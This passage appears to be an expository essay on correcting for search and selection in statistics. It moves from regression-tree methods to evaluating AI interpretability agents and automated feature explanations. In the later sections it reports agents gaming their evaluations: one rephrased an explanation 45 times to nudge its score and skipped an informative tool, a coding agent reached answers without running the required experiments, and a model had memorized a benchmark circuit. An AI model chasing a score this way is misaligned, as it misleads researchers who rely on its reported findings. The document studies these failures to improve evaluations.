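This works because a p-value puts the predictors on the same scale. The test compares the differences between a predictor's category averages with what chance would produce for that number of categories. A meaningless predictor therefore has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05 whether it has two categories or eight. An eight-category predictor still has 127 possible splits, but the program searches them only after it has chosen that predictor.

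Several programs do this with different tests. QUEST, from 1997, uses a standard comparison of averages for ordered predictors and a chi-squared test for unordered ones. GUIDE, which Loh (2002) introduced in *Regression Trees with Unbiased Variable Selection and Interaction Detection*, groups cases by whether they lie above or below the current prediction, then tests whether that grouping is related to each predictor. Conditional inference trees use permutation tests, which compare the observed association with those that appear when the outcomes are shuffled at random.

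Conditional inference trees also correct for the number of predictors, which CHAID's multiplier leaves out. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis explain in *party*, the guide to their software, that the program takes the smallest p-value, calculates how often at least one of as many independent tests as there are predictors would match it by chance, and stops if the result is not significant. With ten predictors, the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.5% to justify a split at the 5% level. This stopping rule makes pruning unnecessary.

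GUIDE also tests for interactions between pairs of predictors. Its predecessor, CRUISE, tested every pair as well as every single predictor. Because there are many more pairs (231 for 22 predictors), CRUISE chose variables on the basis of an interaction test too often. GUIDE tests pairs only if no single predictor passes a Bonferroni-corrected test. When it finds an interaction, it tries splitting on the two variables in each order and keeps the better result. It can therefore find two variables that matter only in combination, unless a third variable passes the test on its own.

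Correcting the selection bias matters mainly for learning which variables are important. Someone who only wants a forecast can mostly ignore the bias. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis (2004) found in *Unbiased recursive partitioning* that their trees predicted as well as those from established exhaustive searches but had a different structure. On real datasets, the basic version of GUIDE had a prediction error within about 20% of CART's.

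### Honest trees

Even a well-pruned tree exaggerates the differences between its groups, because it calculates their averages from the same data it used to choose the splits. Suppose a program separates men and women only if the women's measured average is more than 1 point higher. If the true averages are equal and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 1 point, the program will make this split 16% of the time, and when it does, it will report a difference of 1.5 points on average. In new samples, the difference would average zero.

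Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, proposed "honest" trees for finding subgroups in which a treatment works better or worse, such as patients whom a drug helps more than others. They divide the data at random into two halves, using one to grow and prune the tree and the other to estimate the treatment's effect in each group. The tree may still contain a false split, but the effects estimated from the second half will usually differ little between the two sides of that split.

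They tested this on simulated experiments with 2, 10 or 20 characteristics per person. A 90% confidence interval should contain the true effect 90% of the time. With ordinary adaptive trees, which use all the data for both jobs, the intervals did so only 80 to 85% of the time. With honest trees, the figure was 89 or 90% in every experiment. Honest trees were less precise, however. When both methods had 1,000 cases in total, the adaptive trees' squared error was 7 to 24% lower.

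Athey and Imbens say that researchers can report these intervals without worrying about multiple testing. That is true of the search for splits, but not of choosing which groups to report from the finished tree. In the simulations with 20 characteristics and 1,000 cases in each half, the honest trees had about 12 groups on average. At 90% confidence, roughly one of the 12 intervals would miss the true effect. A researcher who publishes only the most impressive group is dredging again, although a reader can count the groups it was chosen from.

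In *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, Wager and Athey (2015) extended the idea to forests, which average many trees grown on different random samples of the data. They call a tree honest if it uses each person's outcome either to place splits or to estimate effects, but not both. Widely used software now grows honest trees by default.

Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025) argue against that default in *Honesty in Causal Forests*. Honesty removes the exaggeration but leaves less data for the search, so the program finds real subgroups less often. In tests on 7,500 benchmark datasets, honest forests sometimes needed 27% more data to match the accuracy of ordinary ones. Honest forests did reasonably well when effects varied little between people or the variation was hard to detect, and worse when the variation was large. Hou and Fernández-Loría measure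 how accurately a forest predicts the effect on each individual, so their results don't contradict Athey and Imbens. A company deciding whom to send a discount may do better without honesty, but a researcher who wants to publish the effect in a subgroup the program discovered still needs an estimate from data that wasn't used to choose the subgroup.

### Counting the search or setting data aside

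If the search is fully known, correcting for its size can be better than splitting the data, because the correction lets the analyst use the whole sample. Suppose a real yes-or-no predictor is added to the ten meaningless ones in the sample of 1,000, and its two equal groups differ by 0.28 standard deviations. With a Bonferroni correction for all 1,271 possible first splits, the analyst would detect the difference about 64% of the time. An analyst who searches one half of the data and tests the best split on the other half would detect it only about 45% of the time, mostly because a meaningless split often looks best in the smaller sample.

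The correction fails if the count is wrong. Suppose there is nothing to find, and the analyst tried 20 independent outcomes, such as income, savings and hours worked, but reported only the one that gave the best tree. Correcting each tree separately to a 5% false positive rate would still leave a 64% chance of at least one false positive among the 20. A test on data not used in the search keeps the rate at 5%, even if nobody knows how many outcomes the analyst tried, as long as the analyst chose one result to test before looking at that data.

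But the data must be untouched, and random division makes this easy to get wrong. An analyst who dislikes an honest tree's result can divide the same data again with a different random seed. Each division is honest on its own, but choosing the best of 20 results is another search, and every case will have helped choose the splits in some of the 20 trees.

None of these repairs corrects a biased sample. If a survey misses people who work nights, they are missing from both halves of the split sample and from every part in a cross-validation, so the tree will pass these checks and still be wrong about the population.

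The repairs also don't show that a good predictor is a cause. Hothorn and colleagues illustrate their software with counts of tree pipits, a woodland bird, in 86 forest stands. The program chose upper canopy cover (p = 0.002) from nine environmental factors and made a single split. The 24 stands with less than 40% cover had more birds than the other 62. Hothorn and colleagues conclude that cutting the upper canopy around old oaks creates a perfect habitat for the species. That may well be true, but the test only shows that stands with less cover have more pipits. Those stands could differ from the others in ways that felling trees would not reproduce.

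Athey and Imbens avoid this problem for the treatment by assuming that it was assigned at random, or at least at random among people with the same measured characteristics. Splitting the data does not make that assumption true. Even in a randomised trial, the assumption covers only the treatment, not the variable that defines the subgroups. For example, if a drug works better in patients who own a car, buying a car will not necessarily make the drug work better for other patients.

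## Agents that explain circuits in language models

The repairs to tree methods rely either on accounting for the size of the search or on data not used in it. Researchers can test an agent that studies a language model's internals by giving it a circuit that experts have already explained and checking whether it reaches the same conclusions. The published explanation can serve as unused data only if the agent has not already seen it. Tal Haklay, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues built such an agent and found in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) that its model had memorized the best-known circuit.

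### Six published circuits

Most components of these circuits are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current position. The rest are MLPs, which process the information at a single position. Experts had grouped each circuit's components by function.

| Task | What the model has to do | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Complete "John gave a drink to" with the other person's name | GPT-2 small | 18 | 6 |
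| Indirect object | The same | Pythia-160M | 14 | 7 |
| Greater-than | Give a war that began in 1732 a later end year | GPT-2 small | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | Supply the last letter of a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects | Say what colour one of several listed objects is | GPT-2 XL | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Say which object is in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 61 | 4 |

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, and studied one component at a time with three tools:

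- Attention patterns list the earlier words a head looks at.
- The logit lens translates a component's output directly into predicted words, skipping the rest of the network.
- Activation patching tests whether the component matters by swapping in its activity from another prompt.

After each round of results, the agent proposed two to five hypotheses and designed experiments to distinguish between them, often using its own prompts. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. After describing every component, the system sorted them into groups.

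For example, the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. In the published account, this head is a "name mover", which copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent saw that the head put 81 to 87% of its attention on that name and proposed five explanations, including that the head finds the recipient of a gift, anyone who isn't acting, or a name in a certain position. To test these, the agent tried other verbs, changed the order of the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head picks out the person who isn't acting, and that it does this only for humans. It also remarked that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", a claim it had not tested.

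Haklay and colleagues then compared the agent's and the experts' accounts of each component's role, each group's role, and which components belong to which group. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the descriptions matched. Their baseline was a one-shot system in which the agent's underlying model explained each component without running follow-up experiments. The agent looked competitive with the human experts but did no better than the baseline.

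One possible reason is that the follow-up experiments add little. If a head puts 87% of its attention on the right name, that first observation may be enough. A single pass also worked well on a related task in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), where a language model grouped a circuit's features using descriptions of them. On questions that need an intermediate step, such as finding the state a city is in before naming that state's capital, the groups included one for that step in 97 of 100 prompts.

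The other possibility is that the comparison can't measure what the experiments add. The published description of the name mover doesn't mention companies, so the agent's claim that the head works only for humans doesn't affect its score, whether or not the claim is true.

### Recall and guesswork

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, giving it one example sentence and no access to tools or the web. The answer they print lists 16 of the circuit's 18 heads by layer and number in their published groups, but it also includes two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, could also recall parts of the circuit.

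Claude's prior knowledge of the circuit would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned recognising the circuit while analysing it, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's vocabulary, though one description from the one-shot system did call head 9 in layer 9 a "name mover". Both systems also made mistakes, so imperfect agreement with the original paper is not evidence that a model is working without prior knowledge.

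A model can also guess how a circuit works. Claude said every time that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it still said that such a circuit would have to link each object to its box, find the box in the question, then copy the object to the end. This roughly matches the published algorithm, which is easy to infer from the prompt. Claude's guess about where this happens was much less accurate. It put the final retrieval in layers 8 to 11, which would suit a 12-layer model like GPT-2 small, but the published heads that fetch the object are in layers 14 to 29.

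However, the agent was told which component it was studying, so it didn't have to guess the location. That makes some of the published roles very easy to guess. In the greater-than circuit, all eight attention heads pick out the start year and all four MLPs do the comparison. Anyone who knows that attention heads move information and MLPs process it could assign all 12 roles without an experiment. In entity tracking, 40 of the 61 components belong to the group that fetches the object, so an agent that always gave this answer would be right about two-thirds of the time.

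A natural way to correct for guessing is to have the same model explain each component from its name and the task alone, and credit the agent only for what it scores above that. An agent that scores 70% when guessing would score 66% has replicated very little. The one-shot baseline doesn't correct for guessing because it also sees experimental results.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of the experts' labels were doubtful too. Haklay and colleagues used 150 new examples to check one head labeled a "previous-token head", which should attend to the word just before the current one. The previous word received the most attention in only 42% of the examples.

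They also examined the 40 entity-tracking heads that supposedly fetch the right object, using 500 examples. Only 12 of them attended most to that object in more than half the cases. Head 5 in layer 24 attended most to it 17% of the time, and 66% of the time its output most favoured one of the wrong objects. The original account could still be right, because a group of heads can do a job together that few of them do alone. But an agent that described head 5 accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the experts, so disagreement is as hard to interpret as agreement.

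The list of components in a circuit is itself an estimate. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran standard circuit-finding programs on three tasks and three models, drawing a new sample from the same data each time. They divided the number of connections two circuits shared by the number that appeared in either, and the average was 0.56. At that ratio, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72.

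Changing the program's settings had an even larger effect. For the greater-than task in a small Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings. Six of them gave circuits that were about equally good at reproducing the model's answers, with errors of 19 or 20%, but had from 10 to 28 connections. Two of these circuits had an overlap of less than 0.1 with the most typical circuit. If a researcher tries several settings and publishes the circuit that is easiest to explain, readers can't see that selection, and it affects the grade of any agent judged against that circuit.

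### Mixing noise into the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the tools. They shuffled each result at random and gave the system a mixture:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{real result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}$$

The noise level α runs from 0, where the result is genuine, to 1, where it is only a shuffled version. If Claude were reciting the published answer, the noise should make little difference. The test used the indirect-object task and seven noise levels, with three runs of the agent and three of the one-shot system at each level.

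Accuracy hardly changed up to a noise level of 0.7. Above that, it fell substantially for both systems, so memory alone can't explain their scores.

The flat stretch is harder to interpret, because Claude could be relying on memory or finding the pattern despite the noise. The second explanation is plausible. Suppose a head puts 87% of its attention on the recipient's name, and shuffling moves that weight to a random word. At a noise level of 0.7, the name still gets 0.3 × 87% = 26%, while the random word gets 61%. On a single prompt, the random word looks more important. But if the tool shuffles each result separately, the 61% lands on a different word in each prompt while the 26% always lands on the recipient, so comparing ten prompts can still reveal the pattern. At 0.9, the name gets only 9%, and the pattern is much harder to see.

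The drop doesn't rule out that the agent relied on memory either. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. A model that knew the right answer but followed this instruction would report nonsense when its tools returned nonsense. It could still have relied on memory at low noise, when the results agreed with what it remembered. A few genuine results might also help the model recall the published circuit, and noise would remove that cue.

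A more informative test would give the agent real results from a different head, labeled with the original head's number. An agent that relies on evidence would describe the head that produced the results, while one that relies on memory would describe the head it was asked about. Shuffled results can't distinguish the two as clearly because they don't support any particular wrong answer.

### Circuits with known functions

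Researchers can avoid memorised answers by building unpublished circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 small networks that earlier researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting. These programs give the true role of each of the 163 components. The study left out two indirect-object networks because a model might remember that circuit.

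Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a total of three. They ran it with four language models. It chose the correct role from five labels for 67–79% of components, and worked out what the whole network did in 25–83% of cases.

An agent could still get many of the labels right by guessing. Always choosing the most common label would be right 44% of the time. The label counts also suggest that attention heads have only two of the five labels and MLPs have only the other three. If so, choosing the most common label for each type of component would be right 64% of the time, almost as often as the weakest model, Qwen-3-Coder, at 67%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 79%, so it learned something from the networks, but much less than its raw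 score suggests. The written descriptions are harder to guess, and no model averaged above 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Khan and colleagues also removed the testing stage, so the agent's first hypothesis became its answer. The share of networks whose overall task the agent identified fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10 with Claude, but only 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. Experiments therefore help some models when the answer key is reliable. This makes it more likely that the comparison with published circuits understated the value of experiments, although it used different agents and models.

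A correct answer also doesn't show that the agent did the research. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without prescribing any steps. It identified the overall task in 77% of cases, as often as HyVE did with the same model. But it intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in the other four it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. In those 16 cases, any claim about what a component causes has no experimental support, even if it is correct. Detecting this requires inspecting the agent's work, which MechEvalAgent, a system for checking interpretability research, attempts to do.

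Success on artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Other researchers had published the circuit only after the stated training cutoffs of the models that had to explain it, so those models were less likely to have memorised it. Four of its ten components were partly decoys, which seemed to carry the answer but had little effect on it. Claude described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini, which had been best at identifying the artificial networks' tasks, got seven wrong, often because it mistook a component that merely reflects the answer for one that produces it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the gap between Gemini's seven wrong descriptions and Claude's none is unlikely to be luck.

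Claude made two attempts to explain one head in this circuit. It first proposed that the head carries the third number to the end of the sum, but switching the head off made no difference. It then proposed that the head is a backup, and switched it off together with two others that do the same job. Accuracy fell further than when only those two were off. This was a new test that the second hypothesis could have failed. An agent that merely reworded its first idea to fit the results would also have had a "supported" hypothesis after two attempts, so the number of attempts matters less than whether each attempt included a new test.

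Newer agents have more freedom. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that proposes its own hypotheses about how models work, tests them and revises them. They asked it to reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, giving it the main claim of each but not the paper or its code. Human experts graded its findings and its methods, including whether it kept training and test data separate and whether it backed its causal claims with actual interventions. Its average scores on the four parts of the assessment ranged from 83% to 92%.

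Grading the process fixes one weakness of matching answers. But the system knew from the start which result it was supposed to get, like the agents that Fa and Culjak told to find a link between vitamin D and depression. A high score shows that the system can carry out a sound experiment in support of a given claim. Wang and colleagues would have to include false claims to learn whether it would notice them.

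When one of its own findings fails a check, Mechanist revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again, until the conclusion holds up or it runs out of permitted revisions. A finding that passed on the first attempt is stronger than one that passed on the sixth, so readers need to know the number of rounds. Testing the finding on another model also helps readers judge it. In Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, Mechanist found an attention head that seems to carry information about what other people believe. Switching it off cut accuracy on questions about someone's mistaken belief from 86% to 34%, while switching off random heads changed little. Wang and colleagues also report heads of this kind in OLMo, a separate family of models.

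### Choosing the most coherent run

Haklay and colleagues proposed a way to score an agent's groups of attention heads without a human answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly affect the model's predictions. For every pair of heads in a circuit, they swapped the weights that determine where each head attends and measured how much the predictions changed, using 40 examples of each task. They did the same with the weights that determine what each head passes on. The average of the two changes is the distance between the two heads.

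A standard measure, the silhouette score, then rates the groups. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

If a head is 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group, it scores 0.5. A head that is closer to another group than to its own has a negative score. The overall score for the grouping is the average over all heads.

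| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
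| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

On every circuit, both systems did better on average than random groups but no better than the experts. The agent did better than the one-shot system on the two indirect-object circuits and worse on the other three, so this measure doesn't show a clear benefit from the agent's extra experiments either.

The agent's best run beat the experts on three of the five circuits. Haklay and colleagues suggest that users could run an agent several times and keep the most coherent result. Choosing among runs this way is another search, so the selected run's score is subject to the winner's curse.

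The acronym task shows how much this could matter. The agent's runs averaged −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and the best scored 0.30. If half of the variation between runs comes from chance features of the 40 examples, the best run should keep only about half of its lead over the average on new prompts. Its expected score would then be 0.14, slightly below the experts' 0.16. If chance features account for only a tenth of the variation, its expected score would be 0.27. The published scores can't show which case is closer to the truth, because they all come from the same examples.

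Beating the experts' score is also less impressive because there are only eight heads to group. The experts found groups of four, three and one, and there are 280 ways to divide eight heads into groups of those sizes. Random groups scored −0.18 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13. If those scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 280 random groupings would score about 0.19, which is above the experts' score. The agent and the one-shot system's best run both scored higher, at 0.30, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the result. But a program that tried every grouping and kept the best would score at least as well with no understanding of acronyms.

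Coherent groups are not always correct. For the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, runs with more coherent groups also tended to agree more with the experts (a rank correlation of 0.74). In Pythia, the correlation was 0.03, so choosing the most coherent run would not bring the result closer to the published one.

Users could test the idea with little extra work. They would use the first 40 examples to choose a run, then write new examples and recalculate the distances for that run alone. The new examples should also differ in form. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, gave GPT-2 small 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement and looked for the circuit behind each one. The sentence patterns fell into two sets, with substantial overlap between circuits from the same set and almost none between circuits from different sets. An explanation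 that holds up on 40 more sentences of the same pattern could therefore fail when someone phrases the task differently.

Méloux and colleagues found rewording less disruptive, with an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits. They averaged over many prompts before extracting each circuit, which may hide differences between individual patterns. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. If they are right, an agent should at least state which sentence patterns its explanation covers.

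Repeated runs are still useful if nobody discards the ones that disagree. Barez and colleagues recommend generating each explanation several times and sending inconsistent ones for review. On the acronym task, this would flag the wide spread between runs, whereas keeping only the best run would hide it. Average accuracy can also hide differences between runs. Khan and colleagues ran HyVE three times on 31 tasks, and its task accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points with any of the four models. That is reassuring about the agent's overall performance, but two runs with the same accuracy can be right about different circuits. Anyone relying on the explanation of a particular head needs to know how often the agent gives the same explanation for that head.

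## Automated explanations of single features

One layer of a language model can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore ask a language model to explain each feature, then score the explanation automatically. Agents can revise an explanation repeatedly until its score stops rising. Whether this revision produces better explanations depends on what the score measures and how noisy it is.

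### How the scoring works

The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. For instance, it might describe the activity on one word with about 160 active features out of 16,384. The standard procedure then has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record how strongly each passage activates the feature.
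2. Show a language model the passages that activate the feature most, often ten of them, and ask what they have in common.
3. Give the explanation to a language model that can't see the activations, and test how well it predicts them.

There are several ways to do the third step. In detection scoring, the language model reads a mixture of passages and picks out those that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads a passage with some words highlighted and judges whether those words are responsible for the activation. In simulation, an older method that takes more compute, it predicts how strongly the feature activates at each word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

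With thousands of features, some bad explanations will get good scores by chance. Suppose a detection test uses ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, and the explanation is useless, so the scorer guesses every time. The scorer will get at least 17 of the 20 right about once in 776 tries. If all 16,384 features had useless explanations, about 21 of the explanations would score 85% or more. If an agent wrote five useless explanations for each feature and kept the best, about 105 would. Researchers should test the best-explained features again on new passages before presenting them.

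### How much the settings matter

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how much the scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. Their paper, from the ICML machine learning conference, covers about 250 features in each of two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied five things:

- the source of the text (two collections of general web text, Wikipedia, or computer code)
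- the passages (five random draws of ten from the 100 that activate the feature most)
- the model that writes the explanation (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini)
- the wording (the original explanation or one of three paraphrases)
- the type of sparse autoencoder (three designs)

Four pipeline choices together allow 160 different scores for the same feature. Researchers often use the scores to compare types of autoencoder. The purity score measures whether the passages that activate a feature most strongly fit its explanation.

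| Score | Text source | Draw of passages | Explaining model | Wording | Type of autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

The autoencoder's share was also small in Apertus, where it peaked at 15% for detection. The paper's text gives somewhat different figures for a few of these shares, but pipeline choices dominate in both sets of figures.

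The percentages can make the problem look worse than it is for someone comparing autoencoders. They add up to about 100% without counting the differences between features, which the score is meant to measure. Much of the noise in individual scores also cancels out in an average over 250 features. The average detection score in Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws.

Average simulation scores were much less stable, although van der Ben and colleagues describe them as stable under most conditions. The averages ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the draws in Pythia, but only from 0.60 to 0.76 across the three autoencoders. Independent draws for each feature should have given averages within about 0.05 of each other. The draws also ranked in the same order in both language models, with the third highest and the fifth lowest. This suggests that something common to all the features,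 such as a shared random seed, affected each draw. If so, part of the 50% in the table comes from how the study drew its passages.

That problem can't explain the most important result, that the rankings changed between draws, because raising or lowering every score equally leaves the order of the features unchanged. When van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws, the lists shared on average less than one feature for simulation, detection and purity, and about two for fuzzing. Two random lists of ten would share about 0.4. Paraphrasing the explanation changed the rankings little by comparison, with about nine of the top ten features for detection staying the same.

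Ties account for some of the reshuffling, because a detection score based on 20 passages can only move in steps of 0.05, and most features in this experiment were within a step or two of the average. Simulation scores are much finer but can still be unstable. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 because of the passages used to test it.

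Changes between text sources are harder to interpret because a feature can respond to different things in different texts. One Pythia feature responded to bacteria and disease in ordinary text and to computer viruses in code. But the top ten for simulation also changed almost completely between the two collections of general web text, where such specialization is a less likely explanation.

An agent that picks the ten "most interpretable" features from one draw has therefore mostly picked features that scored well by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and reporting how well the rankings agree. This takes little work compared with the research that might build on the chosen features.

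### What a good score can miss

Kseniya Parkhamchuk and Jack Payne checked explanations by hand. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe how they took the first 50 features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B and had Claude Haiku 4.5 explain them using Delphi, a widely used free program. They required each explanation to cover most of the feature's activity, be short, hold up on edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 failed:

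| Problem | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Describes the input when the feature is about predicting the next word | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the wrong explanations said that a feature detects short substrings, when it responds to tokens (words or pieces of words) ending in "u". Another explanation used 89 words for a pattern that the auditors could describe in 14. The 38% failure rate comes from only 50 features, so the rate for similar features could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. The failure rate also depends on strict criteria that the auditors set and applied themselves, and only 4% of the explanations were plainly false.

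Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write its own test sentences, try to disprove its hypothesis, and amplify a feature to see how the model's output changed. On 27 features, it averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and a third score, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Human experts with similar tools averaged 67.6%.

The experts may have scored lower because their explanations were more thorough. Delphi explained one feature as "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. For a feature that predicts upcoming words related to applications, the human described this role and scored 55%, while Delphi described the preceding text and scored 85.5%. The auditors think the human explanations were better but harder for a language model to apply, and that some features may have no simple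 explanation. The experts' low scores don't show which is right, because nobody independent judged the explanations.

The agent's behaviour is clearer evidence of a problem with the score. On one feature, it tested four theories and then rephrased its explanation 45 times for a gain of 2%, without investigating further. It rarely used the tool for studying a feature's effect on the output, because that didn't help its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi. Some of the script's lead could be the winner's curse, which rescoring its choices on new passages would remove. But rescoring wouldn't help with the seven features whose role is to predict the next word, because the score would still reward describing the input.

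### Explanations of untrained networks

Even a correct explanation can fail to show what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the standard procedure to networks with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a Llama model explain and score them.

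In the larger models, the fuzzing scores for random networks were similar to those for trained ones. The scores can still detect a complete absence of structure, since they fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the input with fresh noise at every word, so that repeated occurrences of a word no longer looked the same.

A random network usually preserves the identity of the words it receives. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is active almost only on "Tuesday", and the explanation "the word Tuesday" will predict its activity very well. Unlike the noise that the Automatic Interaction Detector turned into trees, this pattern is real and would show up again in new text. But it comes from the text, and the network didn't have to learn anything to produce it.

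Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks with a simple measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features become more abstract. In random networks, the features stayed tied to one or a few words. The paper therefore doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models, and Heap and colleagues say so explicitly. An earlier version had the broader title *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*.

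Other results limit how far the finding extends. Earlier research on single-layer networks had found that explanation scores did separate trained networks from random ones, and the gap was also larger in the smallest Pythia models. In models trained on chess games, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure than in random ones. However, according to van der Ben and colleagues' summary, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders can do well on technical measures such as reconstruction error and still detect only a small subset of the true features.

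*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. In the proposed test, a researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* randomized copies. The p-value is

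$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

If two of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 3/101, or about 3%.

The paper demonstrates this on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. Probes could tell positive from negative film reviews at every layer of BERT, an older language model, with accuracy well above guessing. But they were not significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, were significantly better than those on the random versions only in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, probes for the location of places were significantly better in the final layers.

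The film-review result was measured against guessing, which was the wrong comparison. Its effects were large compared with guessing, so a correction for multiple tests would not have caught the problem. The result failed the new test, but that doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew in later layers, and a larger experiment might have detected it.

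The new test also needs a correction for multiple comparisons if researchers apply it many times. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is just under 1%. The Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers requires a p-value of about 0.4% or less, so no layer could pass, however good its probe was. For any layer to pass, researchers would need at least 239 random networks.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

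Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, which is very strict for a search over thousands of features. A researcher who plans to follow up 100 features may not mind if five are false leads. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false findings among those reported, and the standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

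$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

where *i* is its position and *q* the acceptable rate, and accepts that result and all those before it.

Suppose an agent tests ten features, the five smallest p-values are those below, and the acceptable rate is 5%:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
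| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |

If the other five are all above 0.05, the procedure accepts four features. Bonferroni would accept only the first, and an analyst who did not correct for multiple comparisons would accept the first five.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, an agent system that uses this procedure. When a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, an agent called FeatureFinder compares each feature's activity on different groups of prompts and applies the correction across all the features. It also requires the difference in activity to be reasonably large.

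The Benjamini–Hochberg correction accounts for the number of features tested, but it works only if the individual p-values are right. In the main description, FeatureFinder compares groups that the user has labelled, which is fine. But in the detailed procedure in the appendix, it tests for differences between clusters of prompts that it formed from the same activations, which inflates the results. Similarly, someone who sorts random numbers into a high half and a low half and then tests whether the halves differ will find a significant difference.

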